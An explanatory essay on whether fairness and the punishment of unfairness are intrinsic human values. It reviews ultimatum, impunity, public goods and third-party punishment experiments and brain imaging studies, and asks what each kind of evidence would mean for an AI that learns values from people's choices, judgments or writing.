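# Fairness and the punishment of unfairness as human values that an AI could learn from people

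## What it would mean for fairness to be an intrinsic value, and how an AI learns values

Many people will give up money rather than accept an unfair share, and some will pay to punish a stranger for treating another stranger badly. Economists and psychologists study this behaviour with simple games in which the players' decisions determine how much real money each receives. The best known is the ultimatum game, which dates from 1982. One player, the proposer, is given a sum of money and offers part of it to a second player, the responder. If the responder accepts, each gets the proposed share, but if she refuses, both get nothing.

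Suppose the sum is 10 dollars, the offer is 2, and the responder turns it down. An AI system is watching to learn what she values, so that it can later act on her behalf. It has seen only that she left with nothing when she could have had 2 dollars. She may dislike having 2 while someone else has 8, or she may want to punish the proposer for a mean offer. She may be following a rule she grew up with and has never examined, or she may think that people who accept bad offers get more of them. If she refuses only to get better offers later, an assistant that bargains for her should accept the 2 dollars from anyone she will never meet again. If she minds the unfairness itself, accepting would mean giving up something she cares about for 2 dollars.

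AI safety researchers call this kind of task value learning. A system learns what people value from evidence, without anyone having to write the values down. The LessWrong forum's entry *Value Learning* traces the idea to a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey. Dewey's agent keeps a pool of candidate utility functions U, or rules for scoring outcomes, instead of starting with just one. It gives each candidate a probability based on the evidence, then picks the action a with the highest expected score over the whole pool, Σ P(U | evidence) × E[U | a]. After the refusal, the candidate "she cares only about how much money she takes home today" should lose most of its probability, but it is hard to decide how to divide that probability among the other explanations.

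### The games

A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, and a proposer who cared only about money, expecting this, would offer the smallest amount possible. Bartoš and Levely (2023), in *Measuring Social Preferences in Developing Economies*, report that this rarely happens, since most proposers offer more and many responders refuse low offers. But a proposer who offers half may be fair-minded or may only fear a refusal. The dictator game removes that fear because one player divides the money and the other has no say. Experimenters usually interpret giving in this game as altruism, though a dislike of inequality or a wish to comply with a norm could also explain it.

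In the impunity game, the responder can still turn down her 2 dollars, but the proposer keeps his 8 either way, so refusing neither punishes him nor evens things out. Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, had the same people respond in both games, with proposers who did not know which one they were in. Responders refused 80:20 splits, the equivalent of 2 dollars out of 10, in 33.3 per cent of cases in the ultimatum game and 6.5 per cent in the impunity game. In *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (2009), the drop was much smaller, from 60–70 per cent to 30–40 per cent, and a similar share refused even when the proposer would never learn of it. A review of the field, *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders*, also reports a general trend towards fewer refusals in the impunity game,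 but the two experiments differ on how many remain.

In a public goods game, several players decide simultaneously how much to put into a common pot. Suppose four players have 10 dollars each, and an experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four, regardless of who contributed. Each dollar contributed then returns 50 cents to every player, including the contributor. If all four put in everything, each ends with 20 dollars. If one is a free rider who keeps his 10 dollars, he ends with 25 and the others with 15 each. In the version with punishment, the players then see who gave what and can pay to reduce another player's earnings, for example 1 dollar to take away 3. This is called costly punishment. Researchers call it altruistic punishment when the punisher gains nothing material and others benefit because the free rider contributes more in later groups. Some players instead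 punish people who contributed generously, which is called antisocial punishment.

The third-party punishment game adds an onlooker to the dictator game. She sees what the dictator gave and may spend her own money to reduce his payoff, even though she loses nothing when he gives little. The ultimatum responder, by contrast, is a second party, because she is retaliating against someone who offered her too little.

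### Three things "intrinsic" can mean

In the plainest sense, fairness is an intrinsic value if people value it for its own sake and would go on valuing it even if it brought them nothing else. People drop an instrumental value when it stops leading to something else. Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, collected everyday cases in which a means had become an end. A sailor goes to sea to earn a living, becomes a rich banker, and still longs for the sea. A good workman cannot bring himself to do sloppy work, even when his high standards cost him money and neither his security nor anyone's praise depends on them. Allport says explicitly that workmanship is learned and is not an instinct.

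Other writers reserve the word "intrinsic", or the special status it implies, for what people find rewarding by nature. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin describes a person's reward function as the innate disposition to treat certain things as good or bad when learning what else to value. Food, sex and some social interactions are treated as good, and injury and illness as bad. People have to learn to value ice cream, books, sports and particular friendships. On this reading, most of what people care about is not intrinsic. That sounds odd in the case of friends, because hardly anyone would say that a person values an old friend only as a means just because she wasn't born valuing him.

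Philosophers of well-being have a further standard, endorsement on reflection. According to Murphy (1999), theorists who hold that a good life consists in fulfilling one's desires broadly agree on counting the desires a person would have under suitable hypothetical conditions, rather than the desires she actually has. Among these theorists, Richard Brandt requires that the person know the established facts, while Henry Sidgwick and Peter Railton require that she have full information. Railton then counts what this informed person would want her actual self to want.

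A value can be innate, held for its own sake, or endorsed on reflection without being all three. Allport's miser, who learned thrift when he was in need and still hoards now that the need has passed, values money for its own sake, but he wasn't born doing so and might regret it if he thought it over. A dieter's taste for sugar is innate, but she would rather not have it. A judge may endorse punishment after long reflection but value it only as a deterrent, so that he would give it up if it stopped deterring. The responder offered 2 dollars may have learned in the school playground that taking a mean split is shameful, and now refuse one from a stranger even though she gains nothing by refusing. Her preference would then be learned and held for its own sake, whether or not she would endorse it once she saw where it came from. So evidence that children acquire fairness from the people around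 them would count against an innate reward for fairness, but would leave open whether adults value fairness as an end.

### Sotala's definition and his test

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016) gives the most useful account of how something learned can become an end, for anyone who wants a machine to learn such ends. Its author, Kaj Sotala, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts by criticising the notion of preference. *Measuring Social Norms and Preferences Using Experimental Games* (2004) explains that economists use the word for the choices people make, especially the trade-offs between things they value. This lets economists model behaviour without knowing the reasons for it, which Sotala sees as a problem.

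One of his examples is a task in which a child points at one of two trays of treats and receives the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats, and get two, although they understand the rule. A learner that assumed they were choosing what they wanted would conclude that they want fewer treats. An addict may want a drug and also want not to want it. A record of choices alone also doesn't show what to do when circumstances change. American law once held that a landowner owned the air above his land without limit. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress and the courts had to work out what the old rule had been for. Similarly, an AI that doesn't know the reason for the refusal of 2 dollars can only guess whether it carries over to a split that a computer drew at random, or to one in which the proposer had earned the 10 dollars.

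Sotala's replacement comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward is the signal the system receives now, while the value function is its estimate of the reward still to come from a situation s if it goes on behaving as it does: V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], where each r is a later reward and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. A strong middle-game position in chess earns no reward itself, but it has high value because it tends to lead to wins. As the system learns, value spreads backwards from rewarding situations to those that usually precede them. Sotala sees the same spread in people with phobias. Someone who avoids zoos for fear of the snakes may come to dread any occasion when a friend might suggest going to one.

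He proposes that human values are concepts that group together situations in which a person has received rewards before. The concept takes on a positive or negative feeling, and the person comes to value what falls under it for its own sake. If even splits have brought a child approval and ended quarrels, the child could come to like fairness itself in this way. He considers a value intrinsic if it keeps its appeal after the original source of reward is gone, and instrumental if it doesn't.

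Sotala defines a person's values by her value function, and he compares this with a design by Eren Sezener that in effect equates them with her reward function. Under Sotala's definition, a learned taste for fairness counts in its own right, whereas if the reward function is the target, the taste matters only through the rewards that produced it, which an AI could in principle supply in some other way. Butlin also doubts that people have a single reward function, since the brain seems to use several learning systems that may run on different rewards.

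Sotala's test is weaker than it looks, because Allport's list of motives that outlive their origins includes tics, stammering and phobias, which are not values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) reports the same objection to theories on which desiring something is just being disposed to bring it about. A woman who tends to stutter does not thereby desire to stutter. The usual repair is to require that the person be disposed to do whatever she believes will bring the thing about. Adding this requirement to Sotala's test would help distinguish valuing fairness from a habit of refusing. A responder who cares about fair shares should pursue them by different means as the situation changes, such as refusing an offer, complaining, or giving up her own money when she is the one ahead, while someone with only the habit would just refuse.

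Time is also a problem because a value function keeps updating, as Sotala stresses. A learner whose rewards have stopped should eventually lose interest, so "survives the cut" has to mean "survives it for long enough", and his paper does not say how long. Allport cites rats that kept taking a long, difficult path for a while after they had learned a short one. An hour in a laboratory does not undo what a person has learned from living for thirty years among people who remember how she behaves, so a single refusal in an anonymous game is limited evidence of what she would do if refusing were never rewarded again.

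### Three routes from people to machine

An AI can get evidence of these values by watching what people choose, collecting their judgements, or reading what they have written. Butlin points out that people value things in many ways, so their choices, opinions and feelings of reward can conflict even when all of them concern fairness.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's choices, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. The learner works out what a person pursuing each candidate reward function would do, and favours the candidates that make the observed choices likely. Suppose it uses Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's model of inequity aversion, in which a person who is behind loses satisfaction in proportion to the gap. If a responder in the ultimatum game accepts 2 dollars out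 of 10, the gap is 6 and the outcome is worth 2 − 6α to her, where α is the strength of her dislike of being behind. Refusing leaves both players with nothing and is worth 0, so a refusal suggests that α is above one third. In the impunity game, the proposer keeps 8 dollars even if she refuses, so refusing is worth −8α and accepting is better for every non-negative α. A learner with only this model would have to treat every refusal in the impunity game as a mistake.

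An AI that infers people's motives from their choices can learn fairness only if the motives it considers include the one people really have, and if people make choices in situations where that motive and its rivals lead to different acts. The AI also needs a sound estimate of choice precision, meaning how reliably a person picks the option she prefers, because even unlimited data on choices may not distinguish odd goals from frequent mistakes.

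An AI could also learn from people's judgments instead of their choices. Developers of chatbots show people two answers, ask which is better, train a second model to predict these judgments, and adjust the chatbot towards answers that the second model scores highly. The system could learn in the same way which divisions of money people call unfair and which punishments they think deserved. This would capture fairness as a value only if people's judgments reflect what they care about when something is at stake. A rater can call an 8–2 split unfair without losing anything, whereas the responder who rejected it gave up 2 dollars. People's explanations for their judgments are even less reliable. Sotala discusses work by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt in which people condemned an act at once and then defended their judgment by citing harms that the story had already ruled out. A system trained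 on such explanations could learn a theory of fairness that its own raters do not follow. Raters would also have to judge cases in which fairness brings no benefit, because otherwise their ratings would not show whether they value fairness for its own sake or only as good policy.

Language models learn values the third way, by learning to predict the next word across an enormous body of human writing. They pick up how people praise, complain, bargain and take revenge. The writing contains much of what people think about fairness, including their reasons, which a refusal or a rating doesn't supply. But a model can learn people's values accurately this way only if the writing reflects what they value and not just what they like to say in public, and if the groups who write little resemble those who write a lot. The text also includes accounts of the ultimatum game, so a model can predict that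 a responder will turn down 2 dollars because its training text describes responders doing so. That prediction need not affect how the model itself would divide 10 dollars.

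## Laboratory games: do people punish unfairness when they gain nothing by it?

In the first ultimatum games, reported in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982), 21 pairs of players divided 4 or 10 German marks. Falk reports in *Experimental and behavioral economics* that proposers offered 37 per cent of the money on average and that 7 of the 21 offered half. When they played again a week later, the average offer fell to 32 per cent and only two proposers offered half. Some responders still would not settle for a small share, and they refused 5 of the 21 offers.

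Later experiments used many more people. *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* (Calvillo and Burgeno, 2015) reports that 45.7 per cent of 184 Californian students refused an offer of 2 dollars out of 10. Another 306 students each answered 20 offers, which they believed came from 20 different people, and refused 73 per cent of the 2-dollar offers. They may have refused more often because they also saw even splits. Only a few randomly chosen students in each group received real money for their decisions, so refusing a 2-dollar offer cost less than 2 dollars on average. Still, no student could earn a better offer by refusing, because they dealt with each proposer once and anonymously.

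### A formula for refusing

Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion, which dates from 1999, also allows for a dislike of being ahead. For two players it is

U = own payoff − α × (amount by which the other has more) − β × (amount by which one has more).

As before, α measures how strongly a person dislikes being behind, and β measures how strongly she dislikes being ahead. An offer of s dollars out of 10 leaves the responder 10 − 2s behind, so she refuses if α is above s / (10 − 2s). For an offer of 2 dollars, the threshold is one third. The table lists these thresholds alongside the refusals of the 306 students.

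| Offer out of 10 dollars | Model predicts refusal if α is above | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 73% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 55% |
| 4 | 2 | 21% |
| 5 | never | 4% |

If every refusal came from a dislike of being behind, roughly a fifth of these students would have an α above 2, meaning they would give up more than 2 dollars to close a gap of 1 dollar. No value of α explains why some students turned down even splits. Those refusals may be mistakes, and if so, some refusals of lower offers may be mistakes too.

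The other number, β, affects the choice of the person dividing the money. Each dollar a dictator keeps makes him 1 dollar richer and widens his lead over the other player by 2 dollars, so the model predicts that he will share equally if β is above one half and give nothing if it is below. It doesn't predict the small gifts that some dictators make.

A responder could also refuse in a moment of anger and change their mind on reflection. Calvillo and Burgeno gave their students puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. Students who solved more of them accepted more offers, but the correlations were small, at about 0.15 in both groups. The earlier studies they review had mixed results. Responders accept more unfair offers after a ten-minute delay and refuse more under time pressure, when short of sleep or when drunk. But in another experiment, people who were better at holding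 back an impulse refused more often. Anger seems to push people towards refusing, but many still refuse after they have had time to calm down.

### Paying to punish free riders and strangers

In the ultimatum game, a responder must accept or reject the offer, and rejecting it punishes the proposer. In a public goods game with punishment, a player can keep her money and do nothing. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter ran the best-known version in 2002 with 240 students in Zurich, who played in groups of four. The experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round so that nobody met the same person twice. Everyone played six rounds with punishment and six without. A player could spend 1 unit of money to take 3 from someone in her group, and 84 per cent did so at least once. Mostly, above-average contributors punished below-average ones. Contributions rose when players could punish and fell sharply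 when they could not.

If a free rider contributed more after being punished, he did so in groups that his punisher would never join, so she gained no money from punishing him. Carpenter and Matthews, in *Norm Enforcement*, point out that the same reasoning applies to the last round of games in which groups stay together, where people also punish although it can no longer earn them money. This rules out only the hope of earning more as a motive. The punisher might still want to improve the free rider's behaviour for the sake of strangers, or to get even with him for the money he cost her. Not all punishment is aimed at free riders, either. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, found that some groups of participants punished high contributors as much as low ones.

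In *Third-party punishment and social norms* (2004), Fehr and Fischbacher removed revenge as a motive by having an outsider do the punishing. A dictator had 100 points and could give up to 50 of them to a recipient who had none. An onlooker had 50 points, and each point she spent on punishment took three from the dictator. The 22 onlookers said in advance what they would do for every possible gift. For each gift below 50, about 60 per cent of them chose to punish. When the dictator gave nothing, onlookers spent 14 points on average, which took 42 from him. He still ended with 58 points, 8 more than if he had shared equally.

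Victims punished unfairness more heavily than outsiders did. In a further experiment, 92 students played in pairs, and each recipient could punish her own dictator in one part and the dictator of another pair in the other. For every 10 points a gift fell short of an even split, victims spent about 4.5 points on punishment and outsiders about 2. A selfish dictator therefore lost money if his victim could punish him, but still gained if only one outsider could.

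Fehr and Fischbacher also let onlookers watch a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to keep 10 points or hand them to the other, who then receives 30. Eleven of 24 onlookers punished a player who kept his points while his partner handed hers over. When both players kept their points, only five onlookers punished them, and the average spent on punishing each player fell from 3.4 points to 0.6. The players did the same thing in both cases, so the onlookers seem to have judged them by a norm of cooperating with people who cooperate.

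Envy could explain some of this. An onlooker with 50 points is behind a dictator who keeps 100. Each point she spends takes 3 from him, which narrows the gap between them by 2 and brings her 1 point closer to the recipient. With two other players, Fehr and Schmidt's model averages the gaps, and it predicts that she will punish him if α + β/2 is above 1. She might do this without caring how he treated the recipient. But in the prisoner's dilemma, an onlooker who saw both players keep their points already had 40 points, while they had 25 each. Punishing them could only put her further ahead, so neither α nor β gives her a reason to do it. The five who punished anyway are too few to settle much, but their choices fit norm enforcement better than envy.

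### The gap, or the intention behind it

Whether responders reject an unequal offer also depends on what else the proposer could have offered. In 2003, Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher had proposers choose between two splits of 10, and responders knew both options. One option was always 8 for the proposer and 2 for the responder. When the other was an even split, 44 per cent of responders refused the 8–2 offer. When it was 2 for the proposer and 8 for the responder, 27 per cent refused. When the only alternative was for the proposer to keep all 10, which made 8–2 the kinder choice, 9 per cent refused. Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts the same response in all three cases because it depends only on the payoffs from the offer, which didn't change.

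Most of the refusals in the first version therefore depended on what the proposer could have offered instead. In a fourth version both options were 8–2, so the proposer had no choice to make, and 18 per cent still refused. Since those responders had no unkind decision to punish, some of them may simply dislike having less than someone else.

Offers from a computer also separate the gap from the intention. In 1995, Sally Blount asked people for the smallest share of 10 dollars they would accept. They wanted 2.91 dollars on average if the other player had made the division and stood to gain from it, but only 1.20 if a chance device had made it. Here too, people disliked the gap itself, but much less than they disliked being treated badly by a person. An assistant that had learned only α, from games with human proposers, would reject computer-drawn splits that its user would accept.

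Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues, who ran the 2009 experiments on private rejection, attribute refusals in the impunity game to emotional commitment. Neither a dislike of the gap nor a wish to punish explains these refusals. A person who gets angry at mean treatment and acts on it, whatever she loses by doing so, is harder to exploit, but only if she can't suppress the anger whenever acting on it is useless. On this account, refusing benefits the responder over a lifetime, though she isn't thinking of that benefit when she refuses. She may just not want to be someone who takes the 2 dollars. Refusal rates differ across the impunity experiments, so it is unclear how common this motive is.

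### Punishing someone who will never know

In 2014, Molly Crockett, Yagiz Özdemir and Ernst Fehr tested whether people punish offenders only to teach them a lesson, which could benefit strangers even if it didn't benefit the punisher. They made some punishments secret. The punished player lost money but never learned that anyone had punished him, so he had no reason to behave differently afterwards. Both victims and onlookers still often paid to punish in secret. Deterrence cannot have been their aim, which leaves retribution, the wish that someone who behaved badly should be worse off for it.

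The researchers also asked people why they punished. Those who said they wanted to deter bad behaviour tended to punish in the way deterrence would require. But people's reports of wanting retribution did not predict how much they spent on secret punishment. Someone who tried to learn this motive by asking people about it would have missed it or attributed it to the wrong people. People may not like to admit to wanting revenge, or may not know they want it.

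Retribution is the best candidate so far for something people value for its own sake, since secret punishment neither earns the punisher money nor improves anyone's behaviour. But it differs from fairness. A person who wants offenders to suffer and a person who wants equal shares will agree about a greedy proposer, but they will disagree if the money can be shared evenly without hurting him.

### Being watched

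A punisher may care what the experimenter thinks of her, even when the offender never learns of the punishment. Kurzban, DeScioli and O'Brien tested this in 2007 with students at the University of Pennsylvania, in *Audience effects on moralistic punishment*. The students read the record of a real game from earlier that day. One player had cooperated, and the other had then defected. The defector took 30 dollars and left his partner with nothing, when both could have had 25. Each student had 10 dollars and could spend any part of it to take three times that amount from the defector.

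Some of the students sealed their money in envelopes and dropped one into a bin on the way out, so not even the experimenter could tell who had paid what. Others knew an experimenter would count their payment with them. A third group had to stand up and announce their payment to a room of about 15 people.

| Who would know | Students who punished | Average spent out of 10 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 42% (13 of 31) | $1.06 |
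| The experimenter | 65% (17 of 26) | $2.54 |
| The experimenter and the other students | 67% (20 of 30) | $3.17 |

Spending on punishment more than doubled with a single observer, and the difference between one observer and a roomful was not statistically significant. At least one student in the announcing group tried to report a false result. Yet nobody wrote afterwards that they had punished because people were watching. They may have been hiding this motive or unaware of it.

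Between half and two thirds of the money people spent on punishing someone who had defected against a stranger thus seems to have been spent to look good. The rest is harder to explain that way. One student who expected total anonymity wrote that there was no reason not to keep as much money as possible, but that they felt they should take at least a little from the defector. A sense of what they ought to do still led people to spend about a dollar on punishment when no one could see. Even this might come from a habit formed in ordinary life.

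Victims appear to care much less about an audience. Kurzban and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick, in which responders could punish a proposer who took $3.40 out of $4 instead of splitting it evenly. They punished him about as often whether or not the experimenter could find out. Kurzban and colleagues suggest that punishing someone who has wronged you and punishing someone who has wronged a stranger could have evolved separately, the first through repeated dealings with the same people and the second through reputation.

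People who punish selfishness on a stranger's behalf can gain a reputation that is worth money. Jillian Jordan, Moshe Hoffman, Paul Bloom and David Rand showed this in 2016 with a game in two stages. An onlooker first decided whether to pay to punish someone who had been selfish towards another player. A newcomer who knew what the onlooker had done then decided how much money to entrust to them. Newcomers trusted punishers more, and punishers did return more of the money. When onlookers could also help the victim, they punished less, and newcomers gave less weight to whether they had punished, because helping was better evidence of good character.

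Onlookers can profit by punishing without having profit in mind, just as Allport's good workman can earn praise without working for it. To judge whether people value punishing unfairness for its own sake, we need to know how much they still punish when it can't improve their reputation. In the Pennsylvania experiment, people in that position spent about a third as much on punishment as people in front of a full room.

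### Helping the victim instead

In most of these games, players can object to unfairness only by making someone poorer, so those who would rather repair the harm cannot. In 2014, Oriel FeldmanHall, Peter Sokol-Hessner, Jay Van Bavel and Elizabeth Phelps gave responders other options, including raising their own payoff to match the proposer's without reducing his. People who had received an unfair offer preferred this to punishing the proposer, even when they could have punished him as well at no cost to themselves. When the same people decided on behalf of someone else who had received an unfair offer, they more often chose the harshest option, which compensated the victim at the proposer's expense.

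This counts against reading ultimatum refusals as a wish to punish. Many of those responders may have wanted their fair share and refused because the game gave them no way to get it. When people have the extra options, the wish for a fair share persists more than the wish to hurt the proposer. People's choices on behalf of others also complicate the usual finding that victims punish more than onlookers, though here the people deciding were not spending their own money.

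Other experiments found a different balance between punishment and compensation. *Neurocognitive mechanisms of reactions to second- and third-party justice violations* (Civai, Huijsmans and Sanfey, 2019) describes one by Stallen and colleagues in which people punished more readily than they compensated, and one by Hu and colleagues in which they did both equally often. In the paper's own experiment, 38 participants saw a player take up to 100 of another player's 200 chips and could pay to punish the taker or to compensate the loser. They had only one of these options on some trials and both on others. In either case, they chose punishment and compensation about equally often. They spent more when more chips were taken, and more on punishing someone who had taken from them than someone who had taken from a stranger.

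The options available in a game affect what people do, so a high rate of punishment in a game that offers no other response overstates how much people want to punish. But compensating a stranger also costs money and earns the giver nothing. People who choose it seem to care about the unfairness at least as much as punishers do, but to be less interested in the culprit.

### Fair-minded and spiteful refusers

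Unlike the experiments above, which compared situations, *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment* (Yamagishi, Li and colleagues, 2017) compared people. The researchers recruited 453 adults from the suburbs of Tokyo and had them play an ultimatum game, a third-party punishment game and up to seven others, including dictator games, prisoner's dilemmas and a trust game. In those seven, nobody could punish or reward a player for what he did, so generosity had no strategic use. The researchers combined the results of these seven games into one generosity score for each person, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A score of 0.35 means about a third of a standard deviation more generous than average.

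Of the 263 people who refused at least one low ultimatum offer, 144 also paid to punish a dictator who had been mean to somebody else. Yamagishi and colleagues call these people altruistic punishers, and their average generosity score was 0.35. The other 119, whom they call spiteful, spent nothing on a stranger's behalf and had an average score of −0.33. The ultimatum game alone would not have shown this difference, because both generous and selfish people can refuse a low offer. Refusers as a whole were no more generous than people who accepted everything.

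"Spiteful" is a strong word for what the second group did. The published averages imply that the 129 people who punished in neither game scored about −0.29, almost the same as the spiteful group. The refusers in that group were therefore about as selfish as ordinary non-punishers, so selfishness alone cannot explain why they refused. They may have wanted to bring the proposer down, as Yamagishi and colleagues think, or they may have cared about fairness only when they were the ones being cheated. A questionnaire gives some support to the harsher explanation. The spiteful group said they would be more satisfied with exploiting a cooperative partner in a prisoner's dilemma than the altruistic group did. Someone who enjoys that cares little about fairness itself, but can still object when unfairness hurts them.

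Two users who refuse the same offer can want different things from an assistant. A user from the altruistic group would probably want it to avoid deals that cheat third parties, while a user from the other group might be content for it to drive the hardest bargain it could. Whether a user also chooses to pay on a stranger's behalf is strong evidence of which group they belong to.

### How punishers feel afterwards

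Perhaps people punish because they expect to feel better. Kevin Carlsmith, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert tested this in 2008 with a public goods game in which a free rider urged everyone else to contribute and then kept his own money. Only some players had the chance to punish him. Those who punished felt worse afterwards than those who never had the chance, but believed they would have felt even worse if they had let him off. People who only imagined the game expected punishment to be satisfying. Carlsmith and his colleagues think punishing kept the free rider on people's minds, while those who couldn't punish moved on to something else.

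If people punish to feel better, they are making a mistake, and would do less of it if they were well informed. An AI that copied their punishments would copy the mistake. The experiment shows what people expected to feel, but they may have had other reasons for punishing. Someone who thinks a free rider deserves to lose money may still think so after learning that punishing him will make her feel worse. People keep painful promises and visit difficult relatives without expecting to enjoy it. Researchers could test which kind of punisher someone is by telling her about these results and seeing whether she still pays to punish.

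### The case against altruistic punishment

Eric Pedersen, Robert Kurzban and Michael McCullough argued in 2013 that researchers had overstated how willing people are to punish on a stranger's behalf. In many experiments, including Fehr and Fischbacher's, onlookers say in advance what they would do about each possible gift. Fehr and Fischbacher had worried that this would dampen emotion and, if anything, make punishment look weaker than it is. Pedersen and his colleagues worried that it would make punishment look stronger, because people are bad at predicting their feelings and an onlooker may imagine being angrier about a stranger's loss than she would be if she saw it happen. An onlooker who is given money and only one thing to spend it on may also infer that the experimenter expects her to spend it.

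In an experiment designed to avoid these problems, victims of unfairness punished, but witnesses did not. The witnesses reported more envy of the selfish player's winnings than anger at his behavior. A further experiment, run on two separate samples, supported the idea that people who only imagine a situation overestimate how angry it would make them.

Earlier results, which Kurzban and colleagues list in their 2007 article, had already varied widely. In a 1986 experiment, 74 per cent of participants gave up money to deprive an unfair player, but the same choice also rewarded a fair one, so many may have been paying to reward the fair player. When other researchers separated punishment from reward in 2002, 15 per cent punished the unfair player, and about as many punished a fair one. When Carpenter and Matthews let people punish free riders in a group other than their own, 10 per cent did.

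Jillian Jordan, Katherine McAuliffe and David Rand replied in 2016 by testing the two main complaints. They had some onlookers commit in advance and others respond to a dictator's actual decision, and they varied how much money the onlookers had. Poorer onlookers reported more envy but did not punish significantly more, and neither did those who committed in advance. Punishment was associated with reported anger, not envy. However, these onlookers were spending only a few cents, and people who would pay that much for a principle may well be unwilling to pay dollars.

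In the experiment by Civai and colleagues, participants also saw each theft before they reacted, and they did punish on strangers' behalf. But they had a budget and a menu of responses in front of them, so the experiment itself may still have suggested punishing. Victims punish under all of these procedures, including the one that Pedersen and colleagues designed to be strict. Onlookers punish less, respond strongly to an audience and sometimes do nothing. It is unclear how often they would step in outside a laboratory, where an offender can hit back.

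## Brain imaging and brain stimulation: is punishing unfairness rewarding?

Games can show that people pay to punish when they gain no money by it, but not why they do it. Some neuroscientists think punishing is rewarding in itself, and they have looked for signs of this by scanning people's brains during the games. They have looked mostly at the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps people select actions and learn from reward. It becomes more active when people win money or expect to.

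The best-known experiment of this kind is reported in *The Neural Basis of Altruistic Punishment* (2004), by de Quervain, Fischbacher and colleagues. In its trust game, players A and B each start with 10 units of money. If A sends his 10 units to B, the experimenter quadruples them, so B has 50 and A has nothing. B can then return 25 or keep everything. Both players then receive 20 more units, and A has one minute to decide whether to punish B with up to 20 points.

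During that minute the researchers scanned A's brain using positron emission tomography (PET), which tracks blood flow with a radioactive tracer. Each A met seven different Bs. Three returned the money and four kept it. The researchers scanned A only during the four betrayals, to limit the radiation. These betrayals differed in who had made the decision and in what a punishment point did.

| Condition | Who decided that B kept the money | Cost of a point to A | Loss to B | A players who punished |
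|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly | B | 1 | 2 | 12 of 14 |
| Free | B | 0 | 2 | 14 of 14 |
| Symbolic | B | 0 | 0 | could not take money |
| Chance | a random device | 1 | 2 | 3 of 14 |

The main comparison is between free and symbolic punishment. In both conditions B had cheated A on purpose, A said he strongly wanted to punish B, and the points cost A nothing. B lost money only in the free condition, and the caudate nucleus, part of the upper (dorsal) striatum, was more active in that condition. It was also more active in the costly and free conditions than in the chance condition. A wish to close the gap doesn't explain this result well, because B had 70 units and A had 20 whether B or the random device had decided.

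Men with more caudate activity in the costly condition also spent more on punishment. That could mean that expecting satisfaction made them spend, or that heavier punishment gave them more satisfaction. To tell these apart, the researchers looked at the 11 men who had punished B as heavily as they could when it was free. Since all 11 had punished equally, the amount of punishment could not explain the differences in their caudate activity. The men with the most activity in the free condition spent the most when punishment cost them money. De Quervain and colleagues conclude that the caudate activity reflected the satisfaction the men expected from punishing.

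The design is clever, but the researchers recruited only 15 right-handed men and excluded one who had not trusted B. Only the comparison that combined all four conditions remained significant after correction for the number of places in the brain they had tested. The separate comparisons, including free against symbolic punishment, met a looser standard for regions they had predicted. They measured the two correlations at points a few millimetres from the peak of the main result. If they picked those points because the correlations were strongest there, the correlations are probably exaggerated.

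The men also never said whether punishing was satisfying. Between scans they rated how unfair B had been and how much they wanted to punish him, and the researchers inferred the satisfaction from activity in the caudate. Even if that inference is right, the researchers leave open whether the men looked forward to something good or to relief from the bad feeling of letting B get away with it.

### Receiving and making fair offers

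A year earlier, Sanfey and colleagues (2003), in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, had found something closer to the second possibility. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen. Nineteen responders each received 20 offers to split 10 dollars. They were told that ten offers came from people they had met beforehand and ten from a computer, but the researchers had fixed all the offers in advance so that everyone saw the same ones.

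Unfair offers produced more activity than fair ones in the anterior insula, a fold of the brain's surface that is also active during pain, hunger, thirst and disgust. The insula responded more to an offer of 1 dollar than to an offer of 2, and more to an unfair offer from a person than to the same offer from a computer. Responders with a stronger insula response refused more unfair offers. The correlation was about 0.45 on the right side, which accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation in how often people refused. If the insula activity reflects distress or disgust, responders may refuse unfair offers to escape an unpleasant feeling, without enjoying the refusal.

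Fair offers might still be enjoyable to receive, but this is hard to test because a fairer offer usually also means more money. To avoid this problem, *The Sunny Side of Fairness* (2008), by Golnaz Tabibnia and her colleagues, compares offers of the same amount, such as $5 out of $10 and $5 out of $23. The participants (12 students, according to UCLA Health's *Brain reacts to fairness as it does to money and chocolate*) said they were happier with the fair offers. Those offers also produced more activity in several reward regions, including the ventral (lower) striatum.

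However, an offer of 5 dollars out of 23 is disappointing as well as unfair. The striatum responds to whether an outcome is better or worse than a person expected, and a responder who sees 23 dollars to divide may hope for more than 5. The researchers could have checked for this by having a chance device make the same divisions. If people reacted just as badly to 5 dollars out of 23 from the device, their reaction would be due more to disappointment than to how someone had treated them.

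Zaki and Mitchell (2011), in *Equitable decision making is associated with neural markers of intrinsic value*, scanned people while they divided money. When participants chose a fair division, brain regions that help compute how much a person values something were active, even if the choice cost the participant money. When they chose an unfair division, the anterior insula was active, and people with a stronger insula response were less willing to choose unfairly. Zaki and Mitchell conclude that prosocial behaviour is "an intrinsic, and intrinsically social, class of reward".

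By "intrinsic" they mean that people aren't acting fairly only because others expect it of them. This is a weaker claim than saying that people value fairness for its own sake. The same regions respond to money, which most people want for what it buys. Someone who values fairness for its own sake and someone who has only learned that it benefits them could both show a value response when they choose an even split.

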